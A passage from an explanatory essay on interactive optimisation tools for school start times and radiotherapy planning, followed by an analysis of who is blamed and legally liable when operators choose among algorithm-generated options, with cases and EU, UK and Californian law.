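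The district kept the new bus routes. By 2019, it was running the algorithm each summer to create a master schedule, which it then changed by hand during the year, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses with an Algorithm* (2019).

### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Arthur Delarue, one of the Boston researchers, for help. A new California law would soon bar middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools from starting before 8:30. The district's 133 schools had been using as many as 18 different start times.

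Delarue, Sébastien Martin (who had also worked on the Boston project) and Zhen Lian replaced the detailed bus calculations with a simpler approximation, which cut the time needed to compute a timetable from about 30 minutes to tens of seconds. At 30 seconds each, an official could try 120 timetables in an hour instead of two, and could follow up an idea during a meeting.

The researchers also stopped looking for a single best answer. They narrowed more than a septillion possibilities to a few thousand that would keep bus costs under control, and built a Google spreadsheet in which policymakers could tick boxes to add constraints and see the best remaining options. By April 2021, the district had settled on start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. The timetable also gave many nearby elementary schools the same finishing time so their teachers could train together. UVA Darden puts the bus savings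 at nearly $5.5 million a year.

The new times took effect in August 2021, except at three schools that moved to 9:30 a year later. In spring 2022, the district surveyed families and staff at its elementary and kindergarten-to-eighth-grade schools to help decide whether to change any times from 2024–25 (SFUSD, 2022). SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* still lists the same three times.

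INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) describes a survey of nearly 28,000 people in which a majority approved of the changes. The researchers' own paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, gives the number as about 27,000. But Patel's student analysis of the survey, *Surprise?* (2023), reports 6,304 responses, so the larger figures may include everyone who was invited to reply.

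Patel's analysis suggests the approval was fairly mild. Average satisfaction was 3.26 out of 5, where 3 meant neutral. Asian respondents averaged 3.41, white respondents 3.24, and African American respondents 2.98. Adjusting for groups that replied less often hardly changed the overall average. Satisfaction depended most on whether parents got the time they wanted.

| Time the parent's school received | Average satisfaction (out of 5) |
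|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

If the process itself had won people over, one might expect parents who got their second choice to be at least neutral. The survey also left out families whose children were all in high school, although the law was mainly meant to make high schools start later.

### Whether the interaction made the difference

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) credits interactive tools for much of San Francisco's success. It says that Boston's plan failed because people felt excluded, and that San Francisco's tools let principals, parents and administrators explore the options. Other accounts, including INFORMS's, mostly describe district leaders and policymakers using the tools. If few parents used them, the tools can't have done much to make parents in general feel included.

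San Francisco also had a legal advantage over Boston. Boston's officials had to persuade families that teenagers' sleep was worth the disruption, but California's legislature had already decided this for San Francisco. The new law ruled out the earliest of the district's three start times, 7:50, for middle and high schools, so the district could use it only for younger children. Parents who disliked the change could argue about which slot a school got, but the district could not keep the old high school times for long.

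The pandemic also helped San Francisco. Its schools were teaching online when the district chose the new times, and the district introduced them as schools reopened, when families were rearranging their mornings anyway. Delarue called this "an opportunity to start with a clean slate". In Boston, the district announced the changes nine months before they were due to start, to people who had arranged jobs and childcare around the existing times.

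The law alone can't explain San Francisco's savings, because other California districts had to obey it too. The California School Boards Association's *Late Start Report 2024* reports that districts had trouble coordinating bus routes and needed extra staff to look after children whose parents dropped them off early. San Francisco saved money while complying a year before the deadline, which suggests that the software helped. But a good optimiser that produced a single timetable might have saved just as much.

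Boston's officials also compared many scenarios before choosing one, so comparing the two cities doesn't isolate the effect of choosing from options rather than accepting a recommendation. A better test would compare districts under the same law, some with interactive tools and others with equally good software that proposed one timetable. Without such a test, it seems reasonable to think the spreadsheet helped San Francisco's officials find a workable compromise, but the evidence that it made the public accept the result is much weaker.

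### Exploring timetables by conversation

Specialists still have to build a spreadsheet, and officials have to be able to express their wishes as constraints. Drossman and colleagues tested whether a language model could do some of this work. Their simplified problem had ten San Francisco schools and the three start times, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 timetables. The model talked to a user, turned the user's wishes into an optimisation problem, and proposed timetables for the user to criticise.

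Other language models played the users. Each had a hidden formula that scored every timetable, but spoke like a principal or parent who might say only that families would hate an earlier start. In nearly 3,500 conversations, back-and-forth discussion led to the simulated user's best timetable 65% of the time. A single exchange did so only 17% of the time, even when the user tried to explain everything at the start. Seeing a concrete proposal apparently helped users express wishes they had left out of their first description.

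Models with specialised instructions and tools did better than general-purpose chatbots. The chatbots sometimes worked through possible timetables without proper optimisation software, or wrote code with errors that the user had no way to notice. The gap narrowed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and may have narrowed further since.

The experiment is better evidence about finding what one person wants than about choosing for a city. Each simulated user had fixed preferences, and the model succeeded if it satisfied that user. A principal could have an excellent conversation with the model and still get a timetable that moves another school's start time to 7:50. Boston's difficulty was mainly this kind of conflict between schools, although a tool that explained the plan to each family in plain language might have lessened the shock for the district.

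### Sliders for radiation dose

In conventional radiotherapy planning, a doctor specifies the dose a tumour should receive and the limits for nearby organs. A specialist planner then adjusts the software's settings by trial and error until the plan looks acceptable, and the doctor approves it or sends it back. The planner may have made several trade-offs between treating the tumour and protecting the organs before the doctor sees the plan.

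Pareto navigation lets someone explore these conflicts. The software first computes a set of Pareto-optimal plans. With nine objectives, the system that Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) used in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* needs at least ten plans and can compute about 36. The software then shows a slider for each objective, and as the user moves one, it blends the computed plans and updates a picture of the dose.

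Suppose one plan gives the tumour an average of 62 gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose, and the rectum 30 Gy. Another gives the tumour 60 Gy and the rectum 24 Gy. Halfway between the two plans, the software shows 61 Gy to the tumour and 27 Gy to the rectum. The user can accept this blend or keep adjusting it. The software then converts the chosen blend into instructions for the treatment machine, and this conversion can change the dose slightly.

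A short list can skip a good compromise between two options. Sliders avoid this problem but are still fairly crude. A doctor who wants to remove one small area of high dose in the bladder may have only one slider for the whole organ, and moving it might lower the dose somewhere else instead.

### When doctors move the sliders

Müller and colleagues asked doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital to replan treatment for 22 past patients, 12 with brain tumours and 10 with prostate cancer. Planners had made the original plans with the same kind of software, using its sliders to choose among computed options. The study therefore compares doctors with planners in making that choice. It does not test whether choosing this way produces better plans than ordinary planning.

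The doctors took an average of 10 minutes for a prostate plan and 16 for a brain plan. With practice, these times fell to about 7 and 15 minutes. Staff estimated that doctors normally spent about 7 minutes on a prostate plan and 20 to 25 on a brain plan, including discussions with planners. Letting doctors navigate also saved the planners' time.

Two weeks later, the doctors compared their own plans with the planners' without knowing which was which. A second doctor, who had not planned any of the treatments, also judged the prostate plans.

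| Judge | Preferred doctor's plan | Preferred planner's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who planned the brain treatments | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Doctor who planned the prostate treatments | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Second doctor, prostate plans | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Both planning doctors tended to prefer the planners' plans to their own, though with so few cases this could easily be chance. Müller and colleagues suggest that experienced planners already know what their doctors want. The doctors also had very little training with the sliders. Although the doctors judged every plan acceptable, the two prostate doctors still disagreed, so the plan a patient receives can depend on which doctor chooses it.

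The doctors made some choices that planners might have avoided. For one brain patient, the doctor exceeded the usual brainstem dose limit to cover the tumour better. Planners usually treat such limits as fixed, but a doctor who knows the patient may decide that an exception is worth the risk. Specialists also disagree about plans when they aren't using sliders. In *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment*, nine doctors and physicists from one department scored the same 65 plans and disagreed about their quality.

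The options also depend on the software's initial inputs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning*, studied 60 patients with cancer of the upper throat, where many delicate organs lie close to the tumour. They compared sets of plans built from standard dose limits with sets built from an automated first plan for each patient. Starting from a patient-specific plan reduced the average dose to part of the larynx by 10.5% and to the swallowing muscles by 8.4%, without noticeably worse results elsewhere.

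The same doctor and planner worked on both versions, so differences between people can't explain the improvement. With the standard limits, the doctor had accepted more radiation to healthy tissue than necessary. Each plan took about five hours to create with the standard method, and the automated first plan added roughly five more, so a few minutes at the sliders can follow many hours of computing.

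### One trade-off for every patient

A department can also use the sliders once to set a policy. *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* (Wheeler, West and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this approach for prostate cancer at two outside centres. Staff at a Welsh cancer centre asked each centre about its priorities and used the sliders on past cases to find suitable weights. Software then used those weights to generate plans automatically for 20 other past patients from each centre.

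An oncologist and a planner at each centre compared the automated plans with the manual ones that patients had received, again without knowing which was which. The oncologists preferred the automated plan in 18 of 20 cases at one centre and 13 of 20 at the other. The average dose to the rectum was lower in the automated plans, by 3.7 Gy and 1.8 Gy respectively. Some of this improvement probably came from the software's consistency rather than the sliders, since manual planning varies a good deal between planners.

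Neither centre took the rectal dose as low as the sliders would have allowed. They stayed fairly close to their existing practice because they were wary of changing the planning method and the dose at once. That caution is sensible, but it shows that people who can see the whole frontier may still choose options close to those they already know.

Using one set of weights assumes that the same balance suits every patient. Unless someone intervened, an older man who mainly wants to avoid bowel problems would get the same trade-off as a younger one who wants the best chance of a cure. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong and recommend comparing a single set of weights with navigation for each patient.

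### Outcomes and patients' priorities

None of these three planning studies measured survival, tumour control or side effects. They used the records of past patients, so nobody could observe how the new plans would have worked. All three report doses, and Müller and colleagues and Wheeler and colleagues also report experts' preferences. A lower dose to the rectum should mean fewer complications if everything else stays the same. But in Müller's study, the doctors' prostate plans spared the rectum and bladder better while covering less of the target area, and a dose comparison can't show whether that trade-off was good for the patients.

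Patients also weren't asked what they wanted in these studies. Doctors' expertise helps them predict what a dose will do, but it doesn't determine how much risk of incontinence a particular person would accept for a better chance of a cure.

Patients can take part in this decision. *Employing the therapeutic operating characteristic (TOC) graph for individualised dose prescription* describes an earlier trial in which men with prostate cancer could choose between two doses with different chances of tumour control and side effects. They had only two options, but they made the choice themselves and would live with the result. van Hienen, Offermann and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the care gap*, report that 88.3% of radiotherapy patients preferred to share decisions with their doctor, while 23.1% had not experienced a choice at their first radiotherapy appointment. More educated patients were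 more likely both to want a shared decision and to get one.

A doctor could show a patient two or three slider settings and explain the likely consequences, without expecting the patient to operate fifteen controls. Someone would still have to translate doses into chances of cure and harm, and those estimates can be uncertain. Even so, asking a patient is much easier than asking the families at 125 schools, because the patient is already meeting with the doctor.

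### Who chose and what they could undo

| | Who set the trade-off | Who bore the result | When someone could revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | District officials, under aims approved by the School Committee | Students, families and staff | Before it took effect, when the district withdrew it |
| San Francisco | District officials, within state law | Students, families and staff | In later school years |
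| Radiotherapy, case by case | A doctor or planner | The patient | Before treatment and, in part, between sessions |
| Radiotherapy, by policy | A department | All its patients with that cancer | For later patients |

In both school districts, the people who chose the timetable had public authority, and the people affected could organise. Boston's families stopped a plan that officials had approved unanimously. Stopping it protected people it might have harmed, but also left many teenagers starting school before 8:00 and kept a less equal timetable. The power to revise a choice can therefore favour people who are better off under the existing arrangement.

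A radiotherapy patient is in a weaker position than the protesting parents, who could see 7:15 on a timetable. A patient who never sees the alternatives cannot know that another position of the slider would have spared the bladder. The standard prostate treatment in Müller's study took 37 sessions, so a doctor could in principle change the plan partway through, but could not undo the radiation already delivered.

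Departments can at least apply what they learn to later patients. After one of Wheeler's two centres saw the results, it gave more priority to sparing the rectum in its manual planning, and its patients' rectal doses stayed lower.

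## Who is blamed and who is liable for the chosen option

When a radiotherapy plan injures a patient, the doctor who picked it is the easiest person to identify. The people who set the software's limits and designed its shortlist may work for a company the patient has never heard of. Courts can also consider whether the hospital and the software's maker are liable, but the result depends on the country, the kind of claim and which records survive.

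### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can absorb the blame, even if they had little control over the system. This protects the system, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. It can happen without anyone planning it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

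Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they were acting on misleading information, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident.

Picking from a set of options looks so much like control that it could make an operator even easier to blame than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were reacting to alarms. A doctor who picks one plan out of four has visibly compared the alternatives, and people may assume that the doctor could have picked a better one.

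A radiotherapy accident in Panama in 2000 and 2001 shows how blame can fall on the people using planning software. Hospital staff wanted to shield patients with more metal blocks than the software allowed, and found a way to enter several blocks as one. The software accepted the data without a warning and calculated treatment times about twice as long as they should have been. Twenty-eight patients received overdoses. Investigators from the International Atomic Energy Agency criticised the software and its instructions, but also found that the hospital hadn't checked the new method by hand. A court later convicted two of the hospital's physicists. They were partly at fault because a manual calculation would have exposed the error, but a warning from the software would have exposed it too.

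### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, which she said she was only listening to.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its software did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The EDPS notes that the NTSB also found Uber's design did too little to make sure the safety driver was watching.

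Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that it was not criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez's main duty was to watch the road, and she could probably have prevented the death by doing so. But Uber had left her alone to do a monotonous job that people are known to do badly, and only she faced a criminal charge.

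### How observers divide the blame

Experiments offer some support for Elish's account. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than its mistake seemed to deserve. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore be too lenient on faulty automation.

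Khullar and colleagues asked Americans whom they would hold liable for an error made with the help of medical AI in *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Respondents could choose more than one party.

| Who should be liable | Public | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 66% | 57% |
| The company that sold the AI | 33% | 44% |
| The hospital or other healthcare organisation | 23% | 29% |

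Both groups named the doctor most often, though doctors were somewhat more willing to name others. Most doctors also held the doctor liable, so self-interest can't fully explain the pattern.

Other evidence suggests that algorithms don't change blame much. For *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran survey experiments about judges who either followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. On average, neither choice shifted the blame as the researchers had predicted, and advice from an algorithm had about the same effect as advice from other sources. A judge has a familiar role and clear authority, so people may blame the judge as they always have.

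None of these experiments gave the decision-maker a set of options. Researchers could easily test whether observers blame a doctor more for picking one of four plans than for accepting a single recommendation, and whether their judgment changes when they learn that the software left out a better plan.

### A patient injured by one of four plans

Blame matters more when it determines who pays. Suppose software shows a doctor four radiotherapy plans for a man with prostate cancer, along with the risks of each. The risks in this example are invented but plausible.

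| Plan | Chance of controlling the tumour | Chance of serious bowel injury |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 8% |
| 3 | 85% | 5% |
| 4 | 80% | 3% |

The doctor picks plan 2 without mentioning the others. A year later, the patient has a permanent bowel injury.

To win a negligence claim against the doctor, the patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below that of a reasonably competent specialist and that this caused the injury. The injury alone is weak evidence of negligence, because plan 2 injures 8% of patients even when everyone does their job well. If competent specialists would accept plan 2, the doctor was probably not negligent in choosing it. The patient would have a stronger case if the doctor had missed a visible error, such as the software marking the bowel in the wrong place on a scan.

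The doctor's silence about the other plans may be a bigger problem. In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. It limited this duty in *McCulloch* (2023), giving the example of a doctor who judges only four of ten possible treatments to be reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion agrees, the doctor need not mention the other six.

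Plan 4 isn't a reasonable treatment just because software displays it, but a doctor who seriously considered it will find it hard to argue later that it wasn't worth mentioning to the patient. It is less clear whether courts would treat four dose plans as alternatives that patients need to hear about, or as technical details of one treatment.

The patient would also have to show that he would have chosen differently and avoided the injury. Suppose he convinces the court that he would have chosen plan 4. If plan 2 injures everyone whom plan 4 would injure, plus some others, the chance that plan 4 would have spared this patient is

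(8 − 3) ÷ 8 = 62.5%

That is more likely than not, which is the usual standard of proof in a civil case.

The hospital may be liable in two ways. It is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, although many American doctors are independent contractors rather than employees. It also has duties of its own, such as providing safe equipment, training staff and adopting sensible procedures. If the hospital gave the doctor five minutes and no training, the patient could argue that the hospital was negligent even if the doctor did as well as anyone could in that time.

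A patient suing the software's maker would claim that the design was defective or that a warning was missing. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product for such claims. In most states, the maker of a medical product can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A maker could therefore print "the clinician must verify every plan" in the manual and argue that the doctor ignored it.

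Software makers have also used contracts to shift liability to users. Koppel and Kreda (2009) described "hold harmless" clauses in American contracts for medical software, which left hospitals and clinicians responsible for errors even when the maker's product had contributed to them. Such a clause can't stop an injured patient from suing the maker, because the patient never signed it, but it can make the hospital pay the damages in the end.

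### When the best plan was never on the list

Suppose a fifth plan existed, with an 88% chance of controlling the tumour and a 5% chance of bowel injury. It dominates plan 2, but the doctor never saw it. Who should be held responsible for the omission depends on why it happened.

| Why the fifth plan was missing | Most natural defendant |
|---|---|
| The software's search contained an error | The maker |
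| The maker's rule for shortening the list removed it, and the manual didn't mention this | The maker |
| The hospital had set a limit that excluded it | The hospital |
| The doctor entered the wrong limit, or ignored a message that the search was incomplete | The doctor |

The maker would probably reply that a trained doctor reviewed the list and approved a plan. This defence is reasonable if plan 2 contained a visible mistake, but much weaker if the list left out a plan, because carefully reviewing four plans doesn't reveal a fifth. The defence is stronger if the doctor could easily have asked for more plans.

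Even if the patient proves that the software was defective, he may lose. The chance that the fifth plan would have spared him is

(8 − 5) ÷ 8 = 37.5%

The patient would probably have had the injury anyway, so he can't show that the omission more likely than not caused it. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better result, but English law generally doesn't for physical injuries. If 1,000 patients received plan 2 instead of the fifth plan, the defect would injure about 30 of them, but none could show that he was one of the 30.

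This gap is a serious problem for anyone who expects lawsuits to prevent good options from being left out. Lawsuits work best when a defect causes an injury that would otherwise be rare. A missing option usually makes a known risk somewhat larger, and a regulator with data on thousands of patients can detect that increase more easily than a court considering one patient's case.

### What jurors make of AI advice

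Jurors' reactions to the software may also affect whether the doctor loses the case. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. People judged the doctor more favourably for accepting a recommendation of standard care, but rejecting a recommendation of non-standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way.

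In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a case where the AI was right and the doctor was wrong. They told 1,334 mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer.

| Missed condition | Sided with the patient when the AI also missed it | Sided with the patient when the AI found it |
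|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case, but mock jurors found it less excusable when the AI had given the correct answer. Telling them how often the AI was wrong reduced this effect. Real jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the case with each other, so these results don't predict verdicts. But they suggest that a record of the AI's advice could matter a lot in court.

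An option set creates a longer record of this kind. If the patient has a bowel injury, his lawyer can point out that plan 4 carried a 3% risk and the doctor accepted 8%. If the tumour comes back instead, the lawyer can point to plan 1. Each plan gives up something that another offers, so after a bad outcome there is nearly always a rejected plan that looks better. Doctors who expect this may choose the plan that is easiest to defend, which isn't necessarily the one that suits the patient. They could protect themselves better, and do more for the patient, by discussing two or three plans with him and writing down his reasons.

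### Dividing the fault between Tesla and a driver

Courts can blame both the operator and the maker of an automated system, as a federal jury in Miami did in *Benavides v. Tesla* in August 2025. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

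Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he had taken his eyes off the road and had his foot on the accelerator. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and allowed drivers to use it on roads for which it wasn't designed. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share came to about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

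The Autopilot verdict shows that a maker can still be liable when an operator is obviously careless, if it could have foreseen the carelessness. The maker of the radiotherapy software would be in a similar position if it advertised its four plans as the best available and knew that busy doctors believed this. However, one jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and Autopilot, unlike the radiotherapy software, doesn't offer its user a set of options.

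Since January 2026, under California law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or that somebody else was at fault, so the law doesn't settle how a doctor and the AI's maker should share liability.

### Product liability in Europe

A European patient will soon have a better claim against the maker. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 rules will still apply to older products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. The patient has to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that the maker was careless. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that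 people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive also makes this easier to prove. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely. The maker can try to rebut the presumption. These rules could help a patient find out that a fifth plan existed, but the claim may still fail if the maker can show that the injury would probably have happened anyway.

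Under the directive, the doctor's mistakes don't reduce what the maker owes the patient. Suppose a court finds the maker 33% responsible for a €1 million loss and the doctor 67%. Under rules like those in the Tesla case, the maker would pay €330,000. Under the directive, the patient could claim the full €1 million from the maker, which could then try to recover some of it from the doctor or hospital under national law.

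The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, and damage to property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone who missed a job interview because of a biased shortlist.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people sue anyone whose fault led an AI to cause harm, including organisations that only used the AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did. Claims against a careless hospital or doctor therefore still depend on each country's rules, and the patient may find it easier to get evidence from the AI's maker than from the hospital.

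### What the AI Act requires of makers and hospitals

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between an AI system's provider and its deployer. The provider, usually the maker, must meet the requirements of Article 14, which include enabling people to override the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, and if it seems to present a risk, stop using it and alert the provider.

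Neither article makes an employed doctor personally responsible for oversight. If the hospital assigns this work to someone who has no time to do it, the hospital has broken the rule.

But neither article applies yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The new dates apply to deployers as well as providers, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Medical technology companies wanted their products to follow medical device rules alone, but MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that they remain subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according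 to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Some option generators may not fall under the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude certain systems that only speed up or approximate traditional mathematical optimisation. A planning tool that learned from past patients would probably count as AI, but one that solved fixed equations might not, even if both showed the doctor the same four plans.

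Breaking the Act can lead to fines, but the Act doesn't itself award damages to an injured patient, so its main effect on his claim may be indirect. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies, the design of a system that offers a closed set of plans with no way to reject them all could become evidence against its maker. The doctor's conduct would also be examined, since IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that it will matter whether the person in charge followed the provider's instructions.

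### The SCHUFA ruling

Some privacy rights depend instead on whether a person was involved enough in a decision for it to count as human. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

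In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made it harder for an organisation to avoid these rules by having someone click on an option. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but refused to explain how it had weighed the data, calling this a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

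The CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in the law. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

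The same gap can arise between the maker of a set of options and the operator who picks one, because the maker can say it only offered alternatives and the operator can say no others were available. The court considered a single score, though, and a list that leaves a real choice may influence the outcome less than a score that almost always settles it.

Article 22 might still change. The Commission proposed amending it as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group European Digital Rights, reports that a compromise text member states were discussing in March appeared to drop that change. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed on their position on 21 October, but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing wording applies until those negotiations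 produce a new law.

### British and Californian tests of human involvement

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. The Act allows more automated decisions than before if people can get an explanation, object and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

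California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions. Much medical and financial information falls under other laws, so hiring is likely to be one of the more important uses covered.

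### Whether picking from a closed set counts

Suppose 100 people apply for a job. Software produces four possible interview lists of ten people, each with a different balance between predicted performance and equal numbers of men and women. A recruiter must pick one. Six applicants appear on all four lists, ten appear on some, and 84 appear on none.

The recruiter's choice between the software's lists affects only the ten applicants who are on some lists but not others. Six applicants are on every list and will get an interview, and 84 are on none and will not. The software alone decided the outcome for 90 of the 100 applicants, so asking whether "the decision" had a human in it is misleading.

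No court seems to have considered such a case, but the wording of the tests suggests the following answers.

| Test | The recruiter must pick one of the four lists | The recruiter can also open any application and change the list |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the SCHUFA ruling | Probably an automated decision for the 84 | Depends on how strongly the recruiter still relies on the lists |
| UK Act of 2025 | Hard to find meaningful involvement for the 84 | Probably meaningful if the recruiter reviews some of the other applications |
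| California's regulations | No human involvement for the 84, because the recruiter can't change the result | Involvement, if the recruiter understands the lists and considers other information |
| AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | Breaks the rule unless the recruiter can reject all four lists | Meets the requirement for a power to override |

The ten are a harder case. A recruiter who compares the four lists carefully has really chosen how to balance performance and equality, but may know nothing about the individuals affected. California's test would probably require the recruiter to look at more than the lists. The British and European tests are less clear about whether comparing the lists is enough.

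The radiotherapy doctor is in a much better position, because he or she knows the patient, can usually ask for another plan, and is free to recommend surgery instead. If the doctor uses these powers, picking one of four plans should count as meaningful involvement under any of the tests. That would change if the hospital forbade any other plan and allowed only a minute for each patient.

The 2025 EDPS guidance, which isn't a legal interpretation, suggests that when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is automated and oversee it effectively. For oversight to be effective, an operator needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, real authority and the right intentions. An operator choosing from a closed set of options can have the right intentions but lack the other three.

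Formal authority to override an algorithm isn't enough if operators can't use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate could mean either that the officers were careless or that the tool was usually right. When an algorithm offers several options, auditors would also need to know how often operators rejected all of them and what happened to those operators.

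### Who should pay

There are good reasons to hold operators liable. A doctor who faces no consequences has less reason to read the four plans carefully. The doctor has also met the patient, and may be the only one who could notice that a plan is wrong for that patient. An injured patient benefits from having a clear defendant, since it can take years to work out which of several companies wrote the faulty part of a program. And if professionals could avoid liability by using software, some would use it for that reason.

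These arguments are strongest for mistakes that the operator can see and correct. They are weak when an error is hidden or an option is missing, because the threat of a lawsuit can't make a doctor notice what the screen doesn't show. Overseers often miss errors even when they can see the relevant information, so making them liable for everything would mostly punish them for bad luck. It could also lead doctors to avoid useful software or to follow whichever plan it lists first.

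Makers have more control over the options and know more about how the software produces them. They can also learn from more patients. Suppose 100 hospitals each treat 200 patients a year, and a flaw injures one patient in 400. Each hospital would see such an injury about once every two years and would probably attribute it to chance. A maker that collected reports from all of them would see 50 a year. It could correct the flaw everywhere with one update and spread the cost of compensation over all its customers.

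Hospitals and other deployers control most of the conditions in which operators use the software. A hospital chooses the software, sets local limits, trains the staff and decides how many patients each doctor must treat. The EDPS warns organisations against treating overseers as "convenient scapegoats" and recommends investigating how the interface, procedures and workload contributed to a failure.

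Putting all the liability on makers would also create problems. A maker might remove an unusual plan that would suit a few patients very well, because it could look reckless in court. Or it might show hundreds of plans, each with a warning, so that nobody could accuse it of leaving one out. The doctor would then be less likely to understand the options.

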